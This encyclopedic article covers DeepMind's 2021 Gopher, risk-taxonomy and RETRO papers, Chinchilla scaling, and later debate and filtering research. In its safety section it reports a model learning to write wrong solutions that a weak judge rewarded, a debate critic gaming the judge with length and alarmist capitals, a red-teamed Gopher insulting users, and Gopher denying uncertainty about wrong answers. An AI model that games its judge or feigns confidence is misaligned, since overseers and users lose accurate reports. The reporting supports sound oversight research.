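# DeepMind's December 2021 release of Gopher, a taxonomy of language model risks, and RETRO

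## What DeepMind published on 8 December 2021 and how it was received

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a blog post and three research papers about large language models. The first paper describes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The second sorts 21 ethical and social risks of such models into six areas, and the third introduces RETRO, a much smaller model that looks up passages of text as it writes. DeepMind was known for a program that beat the best human player at Go and for predicting protein structures. Kahn (2021) pointed out in the Fortune article *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook or Google.

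A language model is a system that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. It can therefore also write: it predicts one piece, adds that piece to the text so far, and predicts again. The pieces are tokens, usually words or parts of words. Formally, the model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

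Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that turn the text so far into a prediction, so that the model gives a higher probability to texts people actually wrote. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Pre-training is the first stage and uses the most computation. In it, the model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that uses less computation and adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, pre-trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens and fine-tuned a version of it for conversation on about 5 billion.

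A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than holding a conversation. When the researchers entered "What am I thinking?", Gopher produced what looks like a diary entry by someone lying awake on a Friday night, which is a plausible continuation. To get a conversation, the researchers first gave the model a description of a polite and respectful Gopher and the opening of its dialogue with an imaginary user. Gopher then continued the dialogue.

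### Size and its critics in 2021

OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown the benefits of size in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and took about ten times the compute of earlier models to train. Rae and colleagues credit it with writing better than any earlier model and with being able to do many different tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Researchers had also found that a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as its size increases, which gave companies some reason to expect better results from a bigger model before paying to train it. Larger models soon followed, including Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion and was larger than Gopher.

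The best-known case against this trend was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability without any grasp of what they mean. In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues list the dangers they took from Bender's paper: models memorise parts of their training text, cost a great deal to train, go stale as the world changes, amplify the biases in their data and produce toxic language. According to VentureBeat, documentation was one of the remedies that Bender and her co-authors recommended. The Gopher paper includes a datasheet for the training data, in a format that Gebru had helped to devise, and a model card, which is a standard summary of a model's uses and limits. DeepMind nevertheless continued to build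 models at the scale that Bender and her co-authors had warned about.

### What the blog post showed

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) discussed each of the three papers in turn. It reported that greater size helped Gopher with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, but did little for logical reasoning or common sense. It also included two conversations with Gopher. In one, Gopher discusses cell biology and supplies a correct Wikipedia link. In the other, it names Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open (it was Emma Raducanu), says that South America has no French-speaking countries, gives the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 (it is 0), and answers "no" when finally asked whether it has any uncertainty about these answers.

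These answers fail in different ways. DeepMind collected Gopher's training text in 2020, before Raducanu's victory, so the right reply was "I don't know." The Gopher paper gives French Guiana as the correct answer on South America, but French Guiana is part of France and not a country, so Gopher's "no" is at least arguable. Only the sum is a plain mistake about something the training text almost certainly contained. The flat denial of doubt at the end makes the exchange worrying, because a reader who can't check the answers can judge them only by how confident they sound.

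The successful conversation is also less accurate than it appears in the post. The Gopher paper includes what is evidently the same exchange as an "Example of Mixed Factuality". Gopher gives "prokaryotes" as the technical name for single-celled organisms, but some single-celled organisms are eukaryotes. The error is small and easy to miss because everything around it is right. Besides confident falsehoods, the post lists repetition and the reflection of stereotypes as failures that persisted at every model size.

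The post covers the taxonomy more briefly. Rae and colleagues defend its breadth by arguing that work on one risk in isolation can make others worse, and they name two gaps. The first is in testing, because existing benchmarks could not measure harms that arise between the model and its user, such as a person believing something false that the model wrote. A benchmark can count Gopher's wrong answers, but finding out how many people would believe its "no" about uncertainty requires a study with human participants. The second gap is in mitigation. For example, researchers knew that models reproduce stereotypes but had only begun to work on how to address this. On RETRO, Rae and colleagues emphasize the lower energy use in training and the possibility of tracing what the model writes back to its sources.

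DeepMind ends by promising that it "will remain cautious and thoughtful" as the research continues, which it says includes mapping risks, researching mitigations and being open about limitations. This is a statement of attitude. DeepMind sets no threshold at which it would hold back a model or stop training one, and no date for closing either gap, so nobody could later show that it had broken the promise.

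### Who got access

DeepMind published papers about Gopher but did not release the model. In the model card, Rae and colleagues list DeepMind researchers as the intended users and state that the company will not make Gopher available to the public. Neither the card nor the blog post offers access to outside researchers. According to the datasheet, DeepMind would also not distribute the training data or the software used to clean it. There was no product either, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, told Kahn that commercial use was not the focus for the time being.

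DeepMind kept Gopher in-house, which spared the public a system that its makers knew to be unreliable. But it also prevented outsiders from repeating the measurements or studying the risks that arise when people interact with the model, which the blog post describes as poorly understood. The model card dates Gopher to December 2020, so DeepMind had about a year to examine the model before announcing it.

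### The argument that safety needs language models

DeepMind expected such harms, but in the Gopher paper Rae and colleagues call the use of language models for developing safe AI a central motivation of the work. They argue, roughly, that people want machines to follow their wishes, including in subtle cases where settling the right behaviour takes detailed discussion. Language is the main medium in which humans convey subtle ideas, so machines have to be capable of that discussion. People must be able to tell machines what they want, and machines must be able to explain what they are doing.

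For more advanced systems the argument goes a step further. Once an AI system does work that a person cannot check directly, someone has to break the checking into parts that a person can manage. Three proposals do this through language:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, human or machine, decides between them.
- Iterated amplification, in the description of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions.
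- Recursive reward modelling, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), stacks models that score other models' work, with human judgement as the ultimate ground.

All of them need models that can follow human discussion and reasoning, which is why Rae and colleagues see a reason to work on highly capable ones. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the blog post and the Gopher paper, had introduced debate as a safety method in 2018. The evidence in 2021 was thin, as the Gopher paper acknowledges. The paper cites one project that had used recursive reward modelling to summarise books in stages, and another that had simulated debate with a question-answering model as judge.

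The obvious objection to building a model that can follow an argument is that it would also be better for every other purpose. Building one would advance the capabilities that safety research is supposed to keep up with and give DeepMind's rivals a reason to hurry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, described Gopher in issue 277 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as DeepMind's response to GPT-3 and its entry into a club that included Microsoft, Inspur and Huawei, but he did not present this competition as a reason against building such models. Withholding the model only partly answers the objection. In an appendix on lessons learned, Rae and colleagues advise "future groups" on how to store a model's numbers during training without losing performance, which would help anyone building a rival. The model card's intended uses also include research on how strong language models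 can contribute to artificial general intelligence. The paper's safety discussion covers toxic output, privacy and bias, but does not address competition.

The strength of the argument depends partly on whether oversight through language works, and there is now some evidence on this. DeepMind has continued to pursue the idea. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that its oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments. A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) published a result from DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge that assigned rewards. When the model simply submitted solutions, it learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call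 reward hacking. In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted and gained whatever share of the vote the solution lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The gain in peak accuracy is modest, and the researchers had to cap the critiques at 150 words to get it, because in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit in the team's blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even under the cap the critic resorted to capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. The judge was a machine, while people set the rules and would audit the results. This differs from the discussion between human and machine that the 2021 argument started from.

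Debate has produced encouraging but not yet impressive results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological subject, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked them to choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Random guessing would score 50%, however, and the low starting accuracy is partly due to the design, in which about half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. DeepMind also argued that machines should explain themselves. Shah and Farquhar report that evidence gathered by an AI system helped people check facts, but that adding the system's reasoning and confidence could make them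 trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

Later evidence, though limited, is consistent with one part of the 2021 argument, the claim that these methods need capable models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried debate with five pairs of models and found that it helped the weaker judge only in the three most capable pairs. Their experiments don't show whether DeepMind had to be one of the companies building such models.

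### Press and forum reception

Hardly any of this reached the press. Reporters mostly wrote about Gopher's size and scores, and put the risks further down. The Verge's *DeepMind tests the limits of large AI language systems with 280-billion-parameter model* (2021) has a typical headline but better content. It is mainly about whether more data and compute can fix the faults of language models, and it quotes Jack Rae on both sides. He told reporters that "this is not an area that has plateaued", but also that "no one at DeepMind thinks scale will be the solution" to stereotypes or to falsehoods that users coax out of a model. The article gives the risk survey one paragraph and RETRO none, and ends with a warning that benchmarks cannot match the complexity of the real world.

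Fortune gave the risks more space and was more suspicious. Kahn praised Gopher's accuracy on specialised subjects and noted that it fell well short of people in common sense and mathematics. Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers, told him that DeepMind did not regard language or scale as "the only way to go" and saw them as part of a broader portfolio. Kahn reported that some researchers had called on companies to stop building such models, and he wrote that DeepMind had "tried to inoculate itself" against this criticism by publishing the ethics paper alongside Gopher. The timing alone can't prove that motive. But he also reported the view of two of the ethics paper's authors that many of the problems have no single fix.

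Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) was the most balanced report, with a section on each paper and the names of all six risk areas. Other coverage emphasized size. The Next Web presented Gopher as a new challenger to GPT-3, and Futurism led with reading comprehension close to a high schooler's, which it called "a startling claim". In January, InfoQ (2022) covered the scores and training data but did not describe the risk paper. Clark left out the taxonomy and RETRO but quoted the passage in which DeepMind calls language models a tool for safe AI, which Fortune, The Verge, Tech Brew and InfoQ had all omitted.

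Forum commenters argued about whether such a system thinks. According to InfoQ, some on Hacker News debated whether language models should be called AI, and one said they were already more accurate than the average person at retrieving technical information. Commenters on Slashdot's post *DeepMind Tests the Limits of Large AI Language Systems With 280-Billion-Parameter Model* were harsher. One called Gopher a "giant bullshitter-bot", a description that fits the tennis answer reasonably well. Others maintained that no statistical model could ever reason logically, which is hard to reconcile with the three quarters of competition problems that Kenton and colleagues' model solved. The Slashdot post quoted The Verge's report at length but stopped just before its paragraph on the risk survey.

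Readers in AI safety had a different complaint. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of DeepMind's 2026 summary, reviewed all three papers for the Alignment Newsletter (2022) the following July. He noted that the taxonomy does not cover alignment risks, in which a system pursues aims its makers never intended, and referred readers to a separate DeepMind paper on those. Debate and related methods are meant to address these risks, so DeepMind had proposed a remedy in the Gopher paper for a risk its taxonomy omits.

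## Gopher: what greater size improved and what it did not

Gopher is the largest of six models that Rae and colleagues trained to study how size affects language models. The other five have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from the same text collection, so differences between them should come from size and the extra compute larger models need to process the same text.

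Each of the smaller models in the series has roughly three to five times as many parameters as the one below it, but Gopher has 39 times as many as the 7.1-billion-parameter model. If Gopher can do something that model can't, the experiment doesn't show whether the ability grew steadily or appeared at some particular size. The models were also all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had almost 7,000 tokens per parameter and Gopher had about one, which later turned out to be far too few.

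DeepMind trained Gopher on about an eighth of MassiveText, its own collection of 2.35 billion documents. Web pages that DeepMind had selected itself made up 48% of the training text, and books made up 27%. DeepMind filtered out explicit web pages with Google's SafeSearch, then kept only pages with 50 to 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, little repetition and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". It also removed near-duplicates and documents that resembled test material. Open datasets such as FineWeb later used DeepMind's rules on quality and repetition.

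### Where size helped

Most of the 152 test tasks are multiple choice. For these, the researchers gave Gopher a question, had it assign a probability to each listed answer, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Gopher therefore did not have to write an answer or show its working, which matters for interpreting the results in mathematics.

Gopher beat the best published score from earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, it scored 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, so Gopher passed the June 2022 forecast at least half a year early. Going by the date on its model card, though, DeepMind already had Gopher when the forecasters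 answered, so part of the surprise was that outsiders didn't know what the company had built.

The most striking gain from size came on RACE-h, a set of high-school reading comprehension questions. The 7.1-billion-parameter model got 30.6% right, not much better than guessing among four options, while Gopher got 71.6%, slightly more than the crowd workers who had taken the test. Other companies' models scored below 50%, but Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a follow-up from DeepMind, that those models saw the questions in a different format, so the scores aren't comparable. Other researchers had passed 90% with a much smaller model, of 223 million parameters, by fine-tuning it on this kind of question.

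Greater size improved performance least in mathematics, logic and common sense. In abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than smaller models in its own family. The gain in common sense was small partly because the smaller models already did fairly well, which left less room for improvement. But Gopher did far better than the smaller models on one task about logical arguments from BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of tests.

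In fact-checking, larger models got better at separating true claims from false ones when they had to rely on memory, but no better at separating false claims from claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Rae and colleagues infer that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply. That fits the conversation in which Gopher gave several wrong answers and then denied any uncertainty.

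"Scaling Language Models" concludes from these results that scale alone is unlikely to bring a breakthrough on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems. The end of the paper allows that new reasoning abilities might still emerge in models larger than Gopher.

### Toxicity and bias

The researchers also tested whether harms grow with model size. To measure toxicity, they used Perspective API, an automatic classifier that scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. They took about 10,000 sentence openings from web text, had each model continue every opening 25 times, and scored the continuations. Larger models produced more toxic text when given toxic openings, although the effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. Toxicity was low at every size when the models were given no opening.

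Larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. Given 20 labelled examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76 on a set of online comments. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller models did no better than guessing. Gopher was still a poor substitute for a purpose-built classifier such as Perspective API, which scores 0.97.

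The upward trend in toxic replies disappeared when the researchers prompted the models to hold a dialogue and be respectful and polite. Toxicity then tended to fall slightly with size, except after the most toxic questions. Larger models may follow the text they are given more closely, whether it is an insult or an instruction. But the instruction was easy to defeat. In a parallel project, DeepMind researchers had Gopher write hostile questions for its own dialogue version, which then insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes, sometimes after mentioning the rule it was breaking.

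To measure gender bias, the team gave the models openings such as "The nurse was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. They found no consistent trend with model size. But changing "was" to "is" changed the measured bias, so the test may be too sensitive to wording to reveal any trend. A second test asked which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Larger models were more accurate overall, but they still did worse on sentences that contradict a stereotype about an occupation than on sentences that match it.

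Every model predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English. Predictions improved with size for both, at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. DeepMind had avoided training a classifier to pick "good" text for MassiveText because it feared that such a filter would erase dialects, but avoiding the filter could not add dialect text that was scarce to begin with.

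### The case for fixing harms after pre-training

Rae and colleagues accept that developers should tackle some harms during pre-training, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages. They argue that many others are better mitigated downstream, meaning after pre-training, through fine-tuning, monitoring, staged release or rules for a particular use.

DeepMind's researchers argued that because pre-training a large model is so expensive, companies do it rarely, and a mistake made there stays until the next model. Developers can quickly correct a mistake made in fine-tuning, which helps when facts or social norms change. Filtering is also error-prone, and other researchers had found that removing supposedly harmful text could damage a model's performance on language by or about marginalised groups.

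The right behaviour also depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation system may have to reproduce it to be accurate. Rae and colleagues give the example of Syria, which Gopher often described with words like "flee" and "escape". Forcing the model to write equally cheerfully about all countries might erase history.

Finally, a product may use one model for several tasks, such as writing replies and checking them for toxicity, and a model trained without toxic text will be bad at detecting it. The measurements support this, since the models that produced more toxic text also recognised it better. Developers can fine-tune separate versions for writing and checking.

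They add, however, that whether a particular harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question. If the downstream methods don't work, the mistake can't be corrected until someone trains a new model.

Later evidence on toxicity mostly favours DeepMind's argument. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum, which made up as much as a quarter of the mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic raw output, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to find and suppress. After the researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, although too much of it reversed the benefit. These models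 are very small, and the result goes further than DeepMind did, since it had claimed only that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to mitigate downstream. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Geoffrey Irving also co-authored this paper.

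The experiment exposes a weakness in the argument from speed. If a developer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it with little compute, so can anyone else who has its parameters. This mattered little for Gopher, because DeepMind did not release its parameters, but it matters a great deal for models that anyone can download. Filtering is also limited, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

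O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project that had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist attack better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that filtering works for biology because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request need no precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits the results for both biology and toxicity.

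Some evidence suggests that timing matters for behaviour as well as knowledge. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models first given safety-oriented data at different points in pre-training, then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems and attacked them. With one method of generating answers, the models given this data from the start were the safest. Developers can also combine pre-training interventions with later safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal and sexual content out of the pre-training text, then training a separate safety model whose behaviour the developers merged into the final model. The 2021 argument has held up reasonably well for toxic language, the harm DeepMind measured, but it applies poorly to dangerous knowledge.

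### Chinchilla and the cost of too little text

Within four months, DeepMind's own research found that Gopher was the wrong size for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, none larger than about 16 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute and varied the size, giving larger models fewer tokens. For each compute budget, prediction error fell as size increased and then rose again, so there was a best size.

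They also fitted a formula for the error L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the last is the error added by having too little text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. For a given C, the values of N and D that minimise the error are proportional to C^a and C^b, where a and b are both close to one half. With four times the compute, a developer should therefore double both the size of the model and the amount of text.

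For Gopher's budget the best size came out at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The sum for each model is:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The rule of six is approximate. A fuller count gives 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, and the researchers treat the two budgets as equal.

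| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and needed much less compute to run, yet it beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Twenty training tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Gopher as undertrained by that standard. DeepMind would have needed about 5.9 trillion tokens and 17 times the training compute to make good use of Gopher's 280 billion parameters.

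Gopher's designers had followed the best advice available, which came from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. It recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace the undertraining of early models, including Gopher, to that advice. They cite research that attributes the 2020 study's disagreement with later findings to technical choices, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune each model. These choices distort results most in small models.

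The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is imperfect because Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a more precise copy of the parameters, and DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gain of more than seven points on MMLU at a quarter of the size. The six-model experiment still shows that extra parameters help when the text stays the same. It can't show that they were the best use of the compute, and Chinchilla is strong evidence that they were not.

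More training text did not solve the problem with mathematics and logic, though. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only eight of the 119 MMLU and BIG-bench tasks, but four of those were college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. The average toxicity score for unprompted text also barely changed, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

### Mathematics after Gopher

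Prompting models to write out their reasoning helped more. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cited the Gopher paper for the point that size alone had not been enough. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (PaLM was a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters). Making the model print a row of dots before the answer gave no such benefit, and neither did asking for the reasoning afterwards, so the gain seems to have come from the intermediate steps themselves.

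*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports how both size and step-by-step prompting affected PaLM's scores on GSM8K problems. When PaLM answered directly, it got 2.1% right with 8 billion parameters and 12.5% with 540 billion. Prompting the largest version to reason step by step, without worked examples, raised its score to 43.0%. Similarly, *Selection-Inference* (2022) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model working through logic problems in steps outperformed a 280-billion-parameter baseline, the same size as Gopher, on a set of ten tasks.

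BIG-Bench Hard, also from 2022, collected 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, recount that leading models scored below the average rater when they answered directly and did better when they wrote out their reasoning. They then rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the answers were right. The model they tested did almost as well as with valid examples, so it was not mainly learning correct logic from them. By 2025 the best models were scoring over 90% on these tasks, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced each task with a harder version.

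By 2026 the model in DeepMind's debate experiments could solve about three quarters of its competition-style problems, and other AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures open for decades.

DeepMind's claim about mathematics concerned scale alone, in models that pick an answer without writing anything down. A system that reasons at length before answering differs from Gopher in more than size, so its success doesn't show what size alone would have done. Refuting the claim would take a much larger model, trained only to predict text and answering directly, that did well at mathematics. PaLM's 12.5% comes closest to that test and supports DeepMind's view, although Lourie and colleagues count PaLM too among the undertrained models.

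Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical reasoning. Gopher may therefore have had some ability that DeepMind's multiple-choice tests missed. Rae and colleagues had also suggested that the weak results in mathematics might point to a limit of the large language model approach. That broader suggestion has held up much less well than the claim about scale alone.

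## The taxonomy of 21 risks from language models

The Gopher team measured toxicity and bias, for which tests already existed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks, many of which researchers did not routinely test for.

The 23 authors worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They gathered risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, as well as from news reports and civil society groups, and added some from their own experience. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also mentions workshops in which DeepMind researchers tried to foresee harms that had not yet happened. All the authors were at DeepMind, and three were also at universities. Although they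 write that the people a stereotype targets are often best placed to recognise it, they left work with affected communities for later.

### The six areas

| Area | How the harm arises | Risks marked observed | Risks marked anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
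| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous facts that it has seen or can infer | Leaking private information | Inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation | The model gives high probability to false or misleading statements | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts | None |
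| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and manipulation; code for cyber attacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | People converse with the system and may treat it as human | Stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploitation of users' trust |
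| Automation, access and environment | Widely used products benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from running models; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

Some of the examples were already documented in 2021. In one test, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. When medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it answered "I think you should".

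Other examples are closer to forecasts. Social networks already used language models to find hate speech, and a government could use the same technique to find its critics. People in one study disclosed more private information to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed mechanical, and a company could exploit this tendency. A model might also take sales from an author by writing similar stories that don't infringe copyright.

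The mechanism given for an area doesn't always fit every risk in it. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the whole first area to models accurately reflecting their training text, but a model does badly in Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers, because that text contains too little Javanese. Stereotypes and privacy each appear in two areas, because some areas group harms by what the model writes and others by who uses it and how. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, but anyone counting incidents by area could count some twice.

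### Why true text can produce false statements

Suppose a model learns from just two sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", and both are true. Weidinger and colleagues point out that it may still consider "Leila owns a cat" reasonably likely. A toy model that predicts each word from the two before it shows why. It starts with Leila or Max equally often, always continues with "owns a", and has seen "car" and "cat" once each after those words:

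P(Leila owns a cat) = P(Leila) · P(owns | Leila) · P(a | Leila owns) · P(cat | owns a) = ½ · 1 · 1 · ½ = ¼

"Leila owns a car" also gets a probability of ¼. A better model would use the name and give "car" a higher probability after "Leila". But to write anything new, it has to give some probability to combinations it has never seen, and the training text doesn't show which of those are true.

Truth is also hard to learn from text because a false sentence can be almost identical to a true one, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", and because some sentences are true only for a time, as "Obama is president" was for eight years. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't fully solve the problem. Their argument establishes that training on true text doesn't guarantee true output, but not how often a model will be wrong, or that further training can't teach it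 to admit ignorance.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely on it. In an invented example, someone asks each model 1,000 questions. She soon notices that the less accurate model is often wrong, so she acts on only 10 of its answers without checking them, and about 5 of those are wrong. She trusts the more accurate model and acts on all 1,000 of its answers unchecked, about 10 of which are wrong.

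This depends on how fast trust grows. The better model makes one fiftieth as many errors, so she would have to act on more than fifty times as many unchecked answers to be misled more often. Fewer errors could also do her more harm if trust led her to ask about medicines instead of films. The comparison also leaves out the 990 correct answers, so it doesn't show which model she should prefer.

### When fixing one harm makes another worse

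To stop a model from producing abuse, a developer can run an automatic classifier over the training text and discard whatever it flags. But these classifiers wrongly flag African American English more often than other English, so the filter removes harmless text in that dialect and the model gets worse at it. Reducing the risk of toxic language this way increases the risk of worse performance for some groups. Gopher predicted African American English less well even without such a filter.

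Filtering the model's output after pre-training doesn't avoid the problem, because the same classifier will block harmless sentences. A developer could instead apply different standards depending on who is speaking, since people may use the same word as a slur or to express their own identity. But that requires knowing or guessing the user's identity, which creates a privacy risk. Weidinger and colleagues argue that avoiding sensitive subjects can also help erase knowledge of history, and give the example of a system that returns nothing for "the Holocaust was" but continues "the Cultural Revolution was".

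"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" recommends tackling the risks together, because making a model less abusive can make it worse at a dialect. But the paper offers no way to decide how much worse is acceptable. It says such thresholds need input from many groups, and leaves the question to future research.

### What the labels mean

Weidinger and colleagues mark 11 risks as observed and 10, including all four malicious uses, as anticipated. Observed risks have already appeared, while anticipated risks need further analysis to establish how likely they are.

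Some of the risks marked as observed rest on thin evidence. One is that models lead users to commit unethical or illegal acts, but the authors describe no user who did so. They cite tests in which GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues to actions, and in which several models failed to predict people's moral judgements. These results don't show that anyone has followed a model's advice. The authors marked disinformation as anticipated, although a student's blog post written by GPT-3 had already reached the top of Hacker News, with few readers noticing that a model wrote it.

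In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues reclassified disinformation as an observed risk and unequal access as an anticipated one. They merged unethical acts into the entry on material harm and wrote only that models "may" advise such behaviour. They discussed mitigations for each observed risk and suggested retrieval for several. They still classified environmental harm from running models as observed, but acknowledged that most of the evidence concerned training. They mistakenly left the total at 21 risks, although the revised headings list 20.

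### Exclusions and critics

The 2021 paper leaves out the benefits of language models, which it says need a separate analysis, so it can't show whether a model does more harm than good. It covers only the operation of models, which excludes the supply of hardware, most of the environmental harm from training, and the working conditions of the people who label data. It also excludes systems that combine language with images or robotics, because they need their own assessments. It leaves superintelligence and capabilities that are several years away to existing work on AI safety and existential risk.

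The taxonomy omits data workers, despite its authors' warning about trade-offs. Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so making a model's language less toxic can mean that those people have to read more abusive text. A developer who used the list to look for side effects would miss this one.

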